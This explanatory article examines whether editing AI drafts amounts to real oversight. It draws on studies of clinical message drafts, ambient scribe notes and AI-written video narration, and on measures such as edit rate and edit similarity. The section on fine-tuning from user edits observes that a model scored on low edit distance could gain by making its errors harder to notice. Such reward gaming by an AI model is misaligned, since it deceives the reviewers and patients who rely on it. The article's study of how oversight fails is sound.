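# Does the option to edit AI drafts produce real human oversight?

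## What must a person do for editing to count as oversight?

In AI-assisted writing, a language model composes or suggests text that a person then sends, signs or publishes. The person can usually change the wording first, and organisations that use such systems often count this step as human oversight, in which someone supervises the machine and can correct it. Whether the person controls the content of the final text depends on what they do with the chance to edit.

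In an ordinary case at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, a patient wrote in about a stool sample after stomach flu. The hospital's records software sent the message and some details from the patient's chart to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, which drafted a reply. According to the draft, norovirus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks after the symptoms, so it would be best to send the sample after that. The clinician kept the three weeks as the period of contagion but advised waiting four weeks before sending the sample. They also named the test, explained what might follow if the value was high, and added some sympathy. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) prints the draft and the sent message side by side. Clinicians in the study could start from the draft or from an empty page, and the software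 did not let them send a draft without reviewing it.

Many hospitals have tried something similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) counts 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients between 2023 and 2025.

### Full drafts and inline suggestions

The Groningen clinician received an AI draft, a complete text to change or approve. An inline suggestion is only a word, phrase or sentence that the model offers while the person is writing, and that the person may take or ignore. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) points out that Google's email tools include both kinds. Smart Compose finishes the writer's sentences, and Smart Reply supplies short replies to use instead of writing one.

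Editing a full draft is a different task from writing with sentence suggestions. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to play legislators' staff and answer letters from constituents. A third could request a full draft, a third could request five candidate sentences at a time, and the rest wrote alone. The model produced about 76% of the words in the final replies in the full-draft group, against about 51% in the sentence group. People with a full draft mostly edited it, while people with sentence suggestions still had to plan the reply and decide when to ask for help. The model was a version of GPT-3, which is now very old, so the exact shares may not apply to current systems, but the difference between the tasks probably does. A full draft comes with its points already selected,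 so the person editing it has to notice if one is missing.

### From the option to edit to effective oversight

The *option to edit* is the ability to change or reject model text before anyone uses it. A clinician has that option even if they approve every draft unread. *Effective oversight* is review that makes the final text measurably more correct, or closer to what the person means, than it would be without review.

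For editing to count as oversight, a person must read the draft attentively, notice its mistakes and correct them properly. That takes time, enough knowledge of the subject, source material to check the text against, and the authority to overrule the draft. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), a small study at an Indian eye hospital, gives an example of this working. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a model's draft. One patient question was whether the surgeon puts a needle in the eye. The draft's answer was no, and a surgeon changed it to yes, for some steps of the operation. A hospital clerk could have read the same draft just as carefully and left the mistake in, for lack of surgical knowledge.

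Editors can miss errors even when they have the source material in front of them. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices edited AI-written narration of videos for blind and low-vision viewers. The editing screen played the video in sync with the draft, but the novices still did not always correct subtle inaccuracies.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reach a similar list from the other direction. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to serve that purpose. Their answer has four parts:

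- *Causal power*: the person can do something that makes a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation to tell what to do and when.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes keeping their mind on the job.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Their first condition excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's interventions by default. A text box would be a pseudo-option if a later step in the software restored the original draft. Their example for self-control is overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

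The fourth condition is easy to overlook because a person can have the time, knowledge and text box needed to edit a draft and still leave it alone. One of the Indian surgeons described doing this with a draft that told patients they could wash their hair in the bath one week after surgery. The surgeon's own advice was two weeks, but he or she left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

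The four conditions describe the position a person is in, while effective oversight, as defined above, is about what happens to the text. A conscientious reviewer can meet all four conditions and still improve nothing if the drafts are flawless. To find out whether review works, one has to take a batch of drafts containing some mistakes and count how many remain after review.

### Counting the mistakes that survive

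A little arithmetic ties the steps together. Let *r* be the share of drafts that the person reads attentively, *d* the chance that an attentive reader notices a mistake, and *c* the chance that a reader who has noticed it repairs it correctly. Then:

surviving errors = errors in drafts × (1 − r·d·c)

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain one error each. The reviewer reads 70% of the drafts attentively (r = 0.7), notices half the errors in those (d = 0.5), and repairs 90% of the errors they notice (c = 0.9). The product r·d·c is 0.315, so review removes about 31 errors and leaves about 69. Of these, 30 are in drafts the reviewer didn't read attentively, 35 were missed despite attentive reading, and three or four were noticed but not repaired correctly.

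Because the three numbers multiply, a weak one limits what the others can achieve. With the same invented figures, making one step perfect at a time gives:

| Change to the review | r | d | c | Surviving errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 68.5 |
| Every repair is correct | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65 |
| Every draft gets an attentive reading | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 55 |
| Attentive readers notice every error | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 37 |

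This formula simplifies by treating all errors as equally bad, though a wrong answer about fasting before surgery matters more than a clumsy phrase. It also assumes that unread drafts contain errors at the same rate as the others. A reviewer who skims routine messages and slows down for risky ones will do better than the formula predicts.

A second term is necessary, because editors also make mistakes:

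errors in final texts = errors in drafts × (1 − r·d·c) + errors that editors introduce

In the eye-hospital study, nine of the answers from the direct-editing condition contained minor slips, namely informal phrasing, bad punctuation or bad grammar. In another condition, the surgeons typed instructions and the model made the changes. One surgeon asked it to remove the third sentence and it removed the second. If the reviewer in the invented example changes 300 drafts, many of which had nothing wrong with them, and 2% of those changes add an error, the six new errors raise the total from 68.5 to 74.5. Someone who edits heavily for style risks adding an error each time they change a draft, but can remove errors only from the faulty ones.

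### Better than what?

Suppose the same people would have made 40 errors if they had written all 1,000 texts without a model. Review cut the total from 100 to about 68, which counts as effective oversight, but the finished texts still contain about 28 more errors than they would have without the drafts. To break even, r·d·c would have to reach 0.6. If r and c stayed the same, people who read the drafts attentively would need to notice more than 95% of the errors. The same quality of review would also break even if the model made 58 errors instead of 100.

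Reviewed drafts can be compared with unreviewed drafts or with text written without a draft, and a study that makes one comparison may not address the other. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, compares reviewed drafts with unreviewed ones. It cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. This large effect counts against any blanket claim that checking a machine's text is only for show. The paper gives no figure for the errors clinicians would have made in notes they typed themselves.

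The eye-hospital study makes the second comparison. Other surgeons rated the answers without knowing how each had been produced. They rarely rated answers as harmful, giving 14 such ratings to answers written from scratch and 7 to drafts the surgeons could edit. By these ratings, the arrangement beat unaided writing, though no patients took part. But the surgeons had left 110 of the 144 drafts untouched, so much of the advantage probably came from the drafts themselves. Sharma and colleagues did not have the full set of drafts rated before editing, so the study can't isolate how much the editing contributed.

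Help from a machine can also lead people to make mistakes they would not have made alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, gave 169 students a simulated diagnosis task. On the ten images where the AI's advice was always wrong, students with the advice made 2.21 errors on average and students without it made 0.69. That comparison covers only cases where the machine fails. An older experiment by Skitka, reported in *Automation*, a report for NASA, also measured overall performance. Students monitored a simple flight simulation with 100 events to respond to, and half of them had an automated aid that announced the events but missed six. Students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Over all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses compared with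 83.68. Neither experiment involved editing text, but the same problem arises in judging edited drafts, where counting only the model's mistakes will underrate the arrangement and the total may hide a new, possibly worse, kind of mistake.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Skitka was part of the group whose cockpit research established the term *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In a study of airline pilots first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot may miss a problem because the system gave no warning, or follow a wrong instruction from the system even though other instruments contradict it. Similarly, a clinician may take a dosage from the draft instead of opening the chart. In the formula, automation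 bias lowers *r* and *d*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluent, assured text strengthens the bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of later judgements to stay close to a first version. Tversky and Kahneman largely introduced the idea to the study of judgement in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), where they argued that people often estimate a number by adjusting an initial value, and usually adjust too little. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, starting from the number on the wheel. The median estimate was 25% among people who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

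Automation bias depends on treating the machine as a substitute for one's own checking. Anchoring doesn't require that trust, since nobody in that experiment had any reason to trust the wheel. It can affect even a sceptical editor who spots a problem and fixes it, but keeps most of the old sentence. Anchoring most directly affects *c*. Extending the finding from numbers to prose requires separate evidence, and Do and colleagues offer a little from their study, where the existing wording could anchor novices' edits.

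### What oversight is meant to protect

So far "error" has mostly meant a factual mistake, which is the easiest kind to count, but people may want more from review than factual correctness. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, argue that a student who accepts AI suggestions uncritically risks a worse text and also loses a chance to think the subject through and some control over what to say and how to say it. The same division applies outside the classroom, where the three concerns are factual correctness, the writer's meaning and the writer's independent judgement.

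Anyone who knows the operation can check whether the needle answer was correct. Meaning, however, has to be judged against what the writer wants to convey. A reply to a constituent could be accurate in every detail and still commit a legislator to more than they intended, and only the legislator's office could tell.

Independent judgement is harder to detect in the text. Advising a patient to wait either one or two weeks before washing their hair is defensible, but this patient received the model's default under the name of a surgeon who would have advised differently. A hospital may welcome this. Another surgeon in the study remarked that the hospital would want all its doctors to give patients the same answer about when to return after surgery, and shared drafts make such consistency more likely. But that consistency conflicts with independent judgement, and counting factual errors does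 not measure how much judgement is lost.

It also makes judgement awkward to measure. One can compare a final text with the facts or with what the writer says they meant, but a colleague in the same study worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". A surgeon who has read "one week" in enough drafts may come to believe it, and will then approve the next such draft and sincerely say that it reflects their view.

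## How much of an AI draft do people change, and what does that show?

Drafting software can store both the model's version and the version a person sent or signed, and a program can compare thousands of such pairs in minutes. The comparison shows what people changed, but it can't show that a surgeon read a draft and agreed with it. The amount of editing also depends on the quality of the drafts, since people presumably change good drafts less than bad ones. It therefore can't measure both oversight and the model's quality unless we already know how good the drafts were or how carefully people read them.

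### Edit rate, edit distance and edit similarity

The *edit rate* is the share of AI drafts that a person changes at all, whether by correcting a comma or rewriting the whole draft. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, eye surgeons left 110 of 144 drafts untouched, so their edit rate was about 24%.

*Edit distance* captures the size of the change. The usual version, Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. *Edit similarity* converts this into a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the draft's wording remains:

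edit similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose a model drafts a paper-folding instruction, "turn the paper 45 degrees", and an editor who knows the fold corrects 45 to 90. The correction changes two of the phrase's 25 characters, counting spaces, so the similarity is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92. That score indicates a small edit, but anyone following the original instruction would have ended up with the wrong shape. In a 1,500-character reply, the same correction would leave a similarity above 0.998.

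A second editor might miss the wrong angle but dislike the wording, and write "rotate the sheet 45 degrees". If we count words instead of characters, the essential correction changes one word in five, for a similarity of 0.8. The pointless rewording changes two, for a similarity of 0.6, so anyone using edit similarity to find the more diligent editor would pick the one who missed the error.

### A pilot with AI-drafted clinic notes

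Much of the best data on editing comes from ambient scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinic note from it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. In the pilot, 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with the tool. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply editing figures for only 960 individual notes (12.7%).

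In those 960 notes, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words, and the middle half of the notes ranged from 2.5% to 21.9%. They left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words changed by each physician ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

"Share of words changed" is a loose description of what the vendor calculated, which was:

(words added + words substituted + words deleted) / words in the final note

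The Davis formula counts added words as changes even if the physician keeps everything the model wrote. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, staff added a median of 50 words and deleted a median of zero across 248 notes. Adding 50 words to a 168-word draft, the median length in that study, and deleting nothing would count as a 23% change. A physician who cut a 200-word draft to 100 words would score 100%, even though the model wrote every word of the signed note.

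The physicians used the same product, so the wide gap between 1.9% and 69.3% probably has more to do with them than with the drafts. Specialty explains some of it. The median change was 8.3% in family practice and 9.5% in internal medicine, but 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat).

The Davis physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors. They found omissions in 18%, invented content in 11.5%, and details the model had included by accident or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%) they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

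Otolaryngologists gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score, so poor quality does not seem to explain the heavy editing in their field. The samples are very small, with editing figures for only 21 otolaryngology notes, but the results are consistent with doctors rewriting sound drafts to suit the habits of their specialty.

### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts word by word with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They sorted 713 edited passages by subject, and a passage could have more than one subject.

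| Subject of the edit | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language style | 7.2% |

In one example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump" to "Keppra 500 mg". Correcting the dose of this epilepsy drug required reading the line and knowing the prescription. Other clinicians changed a past hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or replaced a firm diagnosis of a muscle disease with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. These edits are evidence that clinicians engage with the content of the drafts and don't only polish the prose.

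In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in 30,000 patient encounters from a deployed scribe product. Several of the researchers work for Abridge, which makes such software. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input does not support. The clinician may have known about a recent lab result or remembered an unrecorded conversation. Such changes aren't necessarily right, but they show clinicians adding information that the model could not have supplied.

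The Irvine percentages have several limitations. The style category (7.2%) covers only tone and expressions of certainty. Guo and colleagues often saw clinicians reorganise drafts or turn paragraphs into bullet lists, but their scheme had no category for this, so the figure understates how much clinicians tidied the drafts. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" counts as style, though it can matter a great deal in a diagnosis. An edit about a symptom also need not correct a mistake. One edit changed "cramping" to "cramping at night", and the draft may have been accurate but less specific. Agreement between the coders was only moderate (0.568, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

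More importantly for oversight, the study cannot show what clinicians missed. Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that contained edits, had no recordings of the visits, and did not check whether the drafts or the final notes were correct. A mistake a clinician overlooks produces no edited passage to classify. Sorin and Klang (2026) write in *AI Scribe Safety* that omissions are hard to detect because nothing in the note marks them. If a patient mentions breathlessness and neither the model nor the doctor writes it down, the draft and the final note match on that point.

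### Drafts that people never use

Figures on editing usually cover only the drafts that people chose to start from. In a Stanford pilot in summer 2023, 162 clinicians could start a reply to a patient from an AI draft or a blank page. When a draft was available, they chose it 20% of the time on average. The models have changed a great deal since then, so this figure is mainly of historical interest.

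*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found almost the same level of use, 19.4%, among 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. Changing the model's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

Refusing a draft is the most extreme way to use the option to edit, and a clinician who refuses four drafts in five is not approving them automatically. But the usage figure would be the same if the clinician chose the empty page out of habit, without reading the drafts.

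AI scribes have a similar gap. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers a network of emergency departments where staff started 17,780 recording sessions and signed 13,400 AI notes. About a quarter of the sessions therefore produced no signed AI note to compare with a draft. Some may have failed for technical reasons, and in others the clinician may have abandoned the draft. If clinicians abandon the worst drafts, the remaining ones will need less editing than the model's output as a whole.

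According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians also use the tool only for the sections they consider reliable. They exercise this good judgement before they start editing, so it lowers the measured amount of editing.

### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

In the hypothetical review described earlier, 10% of drafts contained an error and reviewers repaired 31.5% of those errors. Out of 1,000 drafts, the log would contain corrections to 31 or 32, about 3%. Using that figure as the model's error rate would understate it roughly threefold.

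The drafts without a correction wouldn't be safe either. On average, there would be 968.5 of them, and 68.5 would still contain an error. Learning that a draft went through this review without a correction therefore lowers the chance that it is wrong only from 10% to about 7%.

Now suppose that corrections fall by half over the following year. The model may have improved, or the reviewers may have started skimming:

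| Situation | Drafts with an error | Errors repaired | Corrections in the log | Errors left per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 68.5 |
| The model improves | 5% | 31.5% | 1.6% | 34 |
| The reviewers skim | 10% | 15.75% | 1.6% | 84 |

The log shows 1.6% whether or not the reviewers are skimming, but skimming leaves readers with about two and a half times as many errors. A manager who sees only the log could conclude that the model had improved while the final texts were getting worse.

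The same uncertainty applies to the 143 untouched notes at Davis. About a third of the drafts that physicians rated there had some flaw. If the untouched notes were flawed equally often, about 46 entered patients' records with a flaw, and seven or eight with a potentially serious one. If physicians left a note alone only after making sure it was sound, none did. The true number is probably somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the editing figures.

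### Why a high edit rate is ambiguous too

Logs from real use record edits of every kind, so they can also make a model look worse than it is. At Davis, physicians changed 85% of the notes with editing data, but only 32% of the rated drafts scored below perfect. If both figures held for all the notes, physicians would have edited at least half of them with no concern about quality.

Some edits only tidy the draft. Guo and colleagues found clinicians replacing the brand name Lexapro with escitalopram, which is the same drug. Other edits have little to do with the model's accuracy. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians who face more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into their edits. At the Indian eye hospital, one of the main types of edit was adapting generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations.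 Such edits can count as effective oversight even if the draft contained no mistake, because they bring the text closer to what the surgeon means.

The time people spend editing is not a simple guide to how important their edits are either. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long such messages took. Messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling were so frequent that they took the most time overall.

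Heavy editing and no editing can both indicate a problem. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) associates heavy editing with unreliable drafts, which use up the time they were supposed to save, and sending poor drafts unedited with irresponsible use. But heavy editing can also reflect conscientious rewriting, and a draft may go unedited because it was good. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the edit log.

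The most direct evidence would come from checking a random sample of the uncorrected drafts against their sources. In the hypothetical review, a checker who found seven errors in 100 of these drafts could estimate about 68 errors among all 968 or so. Adding the 31.5 errors that reviewers had already repaired gives about 100, the true number. This optimistically assumes that the checker misses nothing, but the estimate would still be much better than the 3% in the log.

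Taylor and colleagues propose a less demanding approach, in which hospitals combine physicians' ratings with the automatic figures and watch for changes in the share of notes that are heavily edited or untouched. They would treat such changes as an early sign that physicians have become less vigilant. Their physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating. A sudden rise in untouched notes would be a good reason to look more closely, though a software update that improved the drafts could also cause one.

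### What a model learns from an unedited draft

Developers also use edit logs, including those for unedited drafts, to train models. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. The model receives a request *x* and writes a draft *y*, which the user turns into a final text *y′*. If the user changes nothing, *y′* = *y*, which they call an "empty edit". Its cost, measured by edit distance, is zero.

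A developer can use such a record in several ways, and the effect of an unedited draft depends on which. The simplest is to train the model to write *y′* whenever it receives *x*. An unedited draft is then treated as a correct answer, mistakes included. In the hypothetical review, the training data would contain 68.5 drafts with their errors intact and 31.5 with the errors repaired, a ratio of about two to one.

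Another method trains the model to prefer *y′* to *y*, on the grounds that the user must have thought the edited text better. The quantity that training tries to increase for each pair is:

log σ(β · [log(π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)) − log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If *y′* and *y* are identical, the two terms in the square brackets cancel whatever probabilities the model assigns, so the empty edit has no effect on training. If the person overlooked an error, training doesn't reinforce it, but the model doesn't learn to avoid it.

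The developer can also train the model to keep the edit distance low, so that an unedited draft gets the best possible score. Misra and colleagues define the ideal model largely this way, as one whose drafts need little editing, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. A mistake that no user corrects does not lower the score. A model could improve its score by making fewer mistakes or by making them harder to notice.

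Their approach assumes that people edit a draft because it is deficient, and that more editing means a worse draft. This is reasonable for matters of taste, since users know whether they like bullet points. It is much less reasonable for a dosage that the user never looked up.

The experiments were in fact about taste. Another language model played the user and edited summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences, such as brevity or a question-and-answer format. A "strong" user edited for every preference on the list, while a "weak" one edited for only some of them at a time. Without extra training, the summaries later needed about 0.95 edits per word of draft. Training on the strong user's final texts brought this down to 0.54, but training on the weak user's final texts only brought it to 0.93. The preference method did better with the weak user's edits, at 0.83, but with the strong user's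 it made things worse than no training, at 1.08. (The figure can exceed 1 because a user may make more edits than the draft has words.)

The results varied between runs, and the pattern was weaker for emails. Still, they suggest that half-hearted editing can remove much of the benefit of learning from final texts. Even the weak user read each draft and tried to improve it, so the experiments don't cover people who approve drafts without reading them.

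### Learning the wrong thing from a good edit

Jeong and colleagues studied a problem with training models on people's edits. If a doctor adds a lab result that the model never received, training on the final note teaches the model to make up lab results.

The researchers tested this on hospital discharge summaries. Real edits to such documents are not public, so they had GPT-5.5 revise AI drafts to match the content and style of summaries that doctors had written. They then trained three small models on the revised texts. After training, the models' summaries covered more of what the doctors had recorded but also contained more unsupported statements. One model's score on a five-point accuracy scale fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and, in eight cases, found that the version from the model without this training was better supported by the records.

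Removing the unsupported edits before training mostly solved the problem. In nine of the ten cases, the nurse practitioners then found the trained model's summary at least as well supported as the untrained model's. The unfiltered result should worry anyone who relies on edit similarity, because training can make a model's summaries more like doctors' notes but less truthful.

The filter only undoes selected edits and restores the draft's wording, so errors the clinician overlooked stay in the training text. The experiment could not measure how much this matters, because the simulated editor had a doctor's finished summary and instructions to match all of its clinical content. A tired clinician would leave many more errors in the draft.

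### Searching for the edits nobody made

In *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) do not assume that an unreviewed answer is correct. They consider a company that has far more AI answers than it can check and must decide which to send to an "editor", which may be a human expert or a stronger AI system. The company tries to leave as few faulty answers as possible among those it doesn't send, while limiting both the cost and the share of reviews that end without a change.

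They prove that the best policy is to send an answer *z* to the editor when:

η(z) > α + β · c(z)

Here η(z) is the probability that the editor would change the answer, and c(z) is the cost of reviewing it. The threshold α rises if the company wants fewer reviews that end without a change, and β rises if its budget is tight. Because a long mathematical derivation takes longer to review than a one-line answer, reviewing it is justified only at a higher probability of error.

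Mirrokni and colleagues' method estimates η(z), which is unknown in practice, from the answers already sent to the editor. On four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the version with a small learned scoring model generally missed fewer faulty answers than a large language model that picked answers for review directly. The researchers could count the missed errors because the questions had known answers, but a company using the method couldn't, because it never learns what the editor would have done with the answers it skipped. The method's mathematical guarantee therefore covers the cost and the share of reviews that end without a change, but not the share of errors missed.

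The method also depends on the editor reading carefully. When the editor makes no change, the software records the answer as confirmed. If confirmations exceed the chosen limit, it raises α and becomes more selective about what it sends. An expert who approved everything without reading would receive fewer and fewer answers to review, because the software would treat those approvals as evidence that hardly any answers needed changing. Mirrokni and colleagues took their editor's decisions from the known answers and had a human and an AI model check 200 examples, so they have not yet tested the method with an inattentive editor.

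## Which mistakes do editors catch, and which get through?

Errors that remain after editing are found only when someone compares the text with its source. Do and colleagues made this comparison for several mistakes in their study of video narration, where the source was a short film that the editors could replay.

### Thirty novices and five videos

The researchers recruited 30 people aged 22 to 35 on a university campus. None had written audio description, which is narration for blind and low-vision viewers. They received guidelines and two half-hour recordings of a professional at work. They then described five YouTube videos of about two minutes each: two cooking videos, a clip from the animated film *Tangled*, a neuroscience lesson and an origami tutorial.

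Every participant in the study worked under every condition, writing the narration for one cooking video from scratch and editing AI drafts for the other four videos, two weaker and two stronger. For the weaker drafts, the model was told only to describe the scene. For the stronger ones, it also received professional guidelines, a transcript of the soundtrack and the descriptions of earlier scenes, and a further step shortened the narration to fit pauses in the dialogue. The weaker neuroscience draft had 63 clips of narration, and the stronger one had 12. A professional describer who reviewed samples thought most clips in the stronger drafts could be corrected in place, but expected an editor to delete the weaker neuroscience draft and start again.

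Participants took about 38 minutes on average to describe a video from scratch, 31 with a weaker draft and 14 with a stronger one. They retained 93% of the stronger drafts and 67% of the weaker ones. These percentages come from a score that covers more than wording. For each clip the editor kept, it is:

retention = 0.45 × text + 0.45 × timing + 0.05 × playback + 0.05 × voice

Each part runs from 0 to 1. *Text* combines edit similarity with measures of meaning and style. *Timing* falls as the editor moves the clip. The last two parts record whether the editor changed how the video plays during the narration and whether they replaced the synthetic voice. Deleted clips score zero, and clips the editor adds count entirely as human work. As with edit similarity, correcting a number barely changes the score, whereas deleting a superfluous clip lowers it a lot.

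Much of the extra work on the weaker drafts was deletion. Participants deleted 664 clips from them, of which 549 (83%) repeated something in a neighbouring clip. Only 19 (3%) were false, all in the origami video. Participants also deleted 55 clips from the stronger drafts, none for being false.

### What the novices repaired and what they missed

The novices did make useful repairs. They added 95 clips to the weaker drafts to supply information the model had left out. Most of these were in *Tangled*, where one editor described a character slipping through a window and shutting it behind him. In the origami video, participants corrected a description of a horizontal fold as diagonal.

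The same origami draft included the instruction "turn the paper 45 degrees", but the video showed a turn of 90 degrees. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The neuroscience draft described a circle around the centre of the neuron, but the circle on screen surrounded the centre of the part with the dendrites, the branches that receive signals. The professional describer noticed the mistake, but only two of 15 novices revised the phrase, and one of those two just removed the word "center".

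The result was different for a cooking video that prominently displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder. Both AI drafts omitted this instruction. Of the 16 people who wrote the narration from scratch, 14 included the baking powder, compared with five of the eight who edited the stronger draft and one of the six who edited the weaker one.

These groups are very small. If the quality of the draft made no difference, a gap at least as wide as that between five in eight and one in six would still occur about 14% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. A gap at least as wide as that between the weaker draft and the blank page would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so for this ingredient, people with a weak draft probably did worse than they would have without a draft. They also made many more corrections than people with the stronger draft, which may have left them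 less attention for the screen.

The stronger drafts contained all three mistakes. Of the editors, 8% changed the mistake about the angle, 13% the one about the neuron and 63% the one about the baking powder. The earlier formula for surviving errors used a single number, *d*, for the chance that an attentive reader notices a mistake. These cases suggest that *d* depends heavily on the mistake, so a reviewer's average detection rate could hide a kind of error they almost always miss.

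Some edits fixed one fault but left another. One participant added that a character in *Tangled* was hiding behind a clothes hanger, but kept the draft's phrase "the woman" where a describer would normally name Rapunzel. Another editor introduced a new problem by changing the draft's mention of fritters with chili sauce to fritters "which can be served with ketchup". The video showed only a red sauce. The model had taken "chili sauce" from the video's YouTube description, which did not appear on the editing screen, so the editor could not check it there.

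It can also be unclear whether an edit is a mistake. One participant wrote that a character was "afraid that he may wake up at any moment". Traditional guidelines discourage describers from interpreting characters' feelings, but some recent research suggests that interpretation can help blind and low-vision audiences.

The study included no professional editors, and no blind or low-vision viewers judged the finished narration. Do and colleagues describe selected mistakes instead of counting every error, so their cases don't show how often errors survive editing overall. Nobody described the origami or neuroscience videos from scratch, so it is unclear whether a novice doing so would have misjudged the angle too, or avoided the mistake by writing only "turn the paper".

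### Errors in the drafts that clinicians used and discarded

Clinicians know more about what they are editing than the novices did, and they can also reject a draft altogether. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined AI drafts for 1,570 patient messages at Stanford Health Care. Clinicians used 132 of the drafts and discarded the other 1,438. The drafts they used contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and the discarded ones contained 989 (0.69 per draft).

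Discarding is thus a form of oversight if clinicians do it because of what the draft contains. A random 132 drafts would have held about 86 errors. The 132 that clinicians picked held 36, so their selection may have kept out about 50 errors before any editing. We can't infer much about clinicians' judgement from the other discarded errors, because any way of rejecting 92% of the drafts would have removed most of them.

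*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports live trials in which clinicians used between 12% and about 36% of drafts. In their comments, clinicians in the 2023 Stanford pilot named tone, relevance and accuracy as barriers to using the drafts. This suggests that clinicians rejected at least some drafts because of problems they saw in the text.

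But the gap between 0.27 and 0.69 may be partly due to differences in how hard the messages were to answer, which the comparison does not adjust for. A request to confirm an appointment is easy for a model to answer and gives a clinician little reason to start again. A message with three medical questions is more likely to get a faulty draft, and the clinician is also more likely to want to write the reply personally. Among the types of error, the largest difference in frequency was in incomplete answers to the patient's question, which were 8.0 percentage points less common in used drafts. That is consistent with clinicians choosing drafts carefully, but also with them tending to use drafts for simple questions.

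Other conspicuous faults were rarer in the used drafts as well. Lack of empathy was 4.0 points less common, data from the wrong patient 2.4 points and a wrong name in the greeting 2.3 points. Some subtler clinical errors went the other way:

| Error | Difference in used drafts |
|---|---|
| Missed escalation of care, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent help | +1.1 points |
| Advice that conflicts with a clinical guideline or standard of care | +0.9 points |
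| Missing instructions on what to do if things get worse | +0.4 points |
| Failure to mention other possible diagnoses | +0.3 points |

One draft is about 0.8% of 132, so each of these increases could come from one or two drafts. Chen and colleagues expected obvious flaws to put clinicians off and subtle ones to go unnoticed. The increases fit that expectation but are much too small to establish it. The figures also describe the drafts before editing, so a clinician who used a draft with a missed escalation may have added the warning before sending it.

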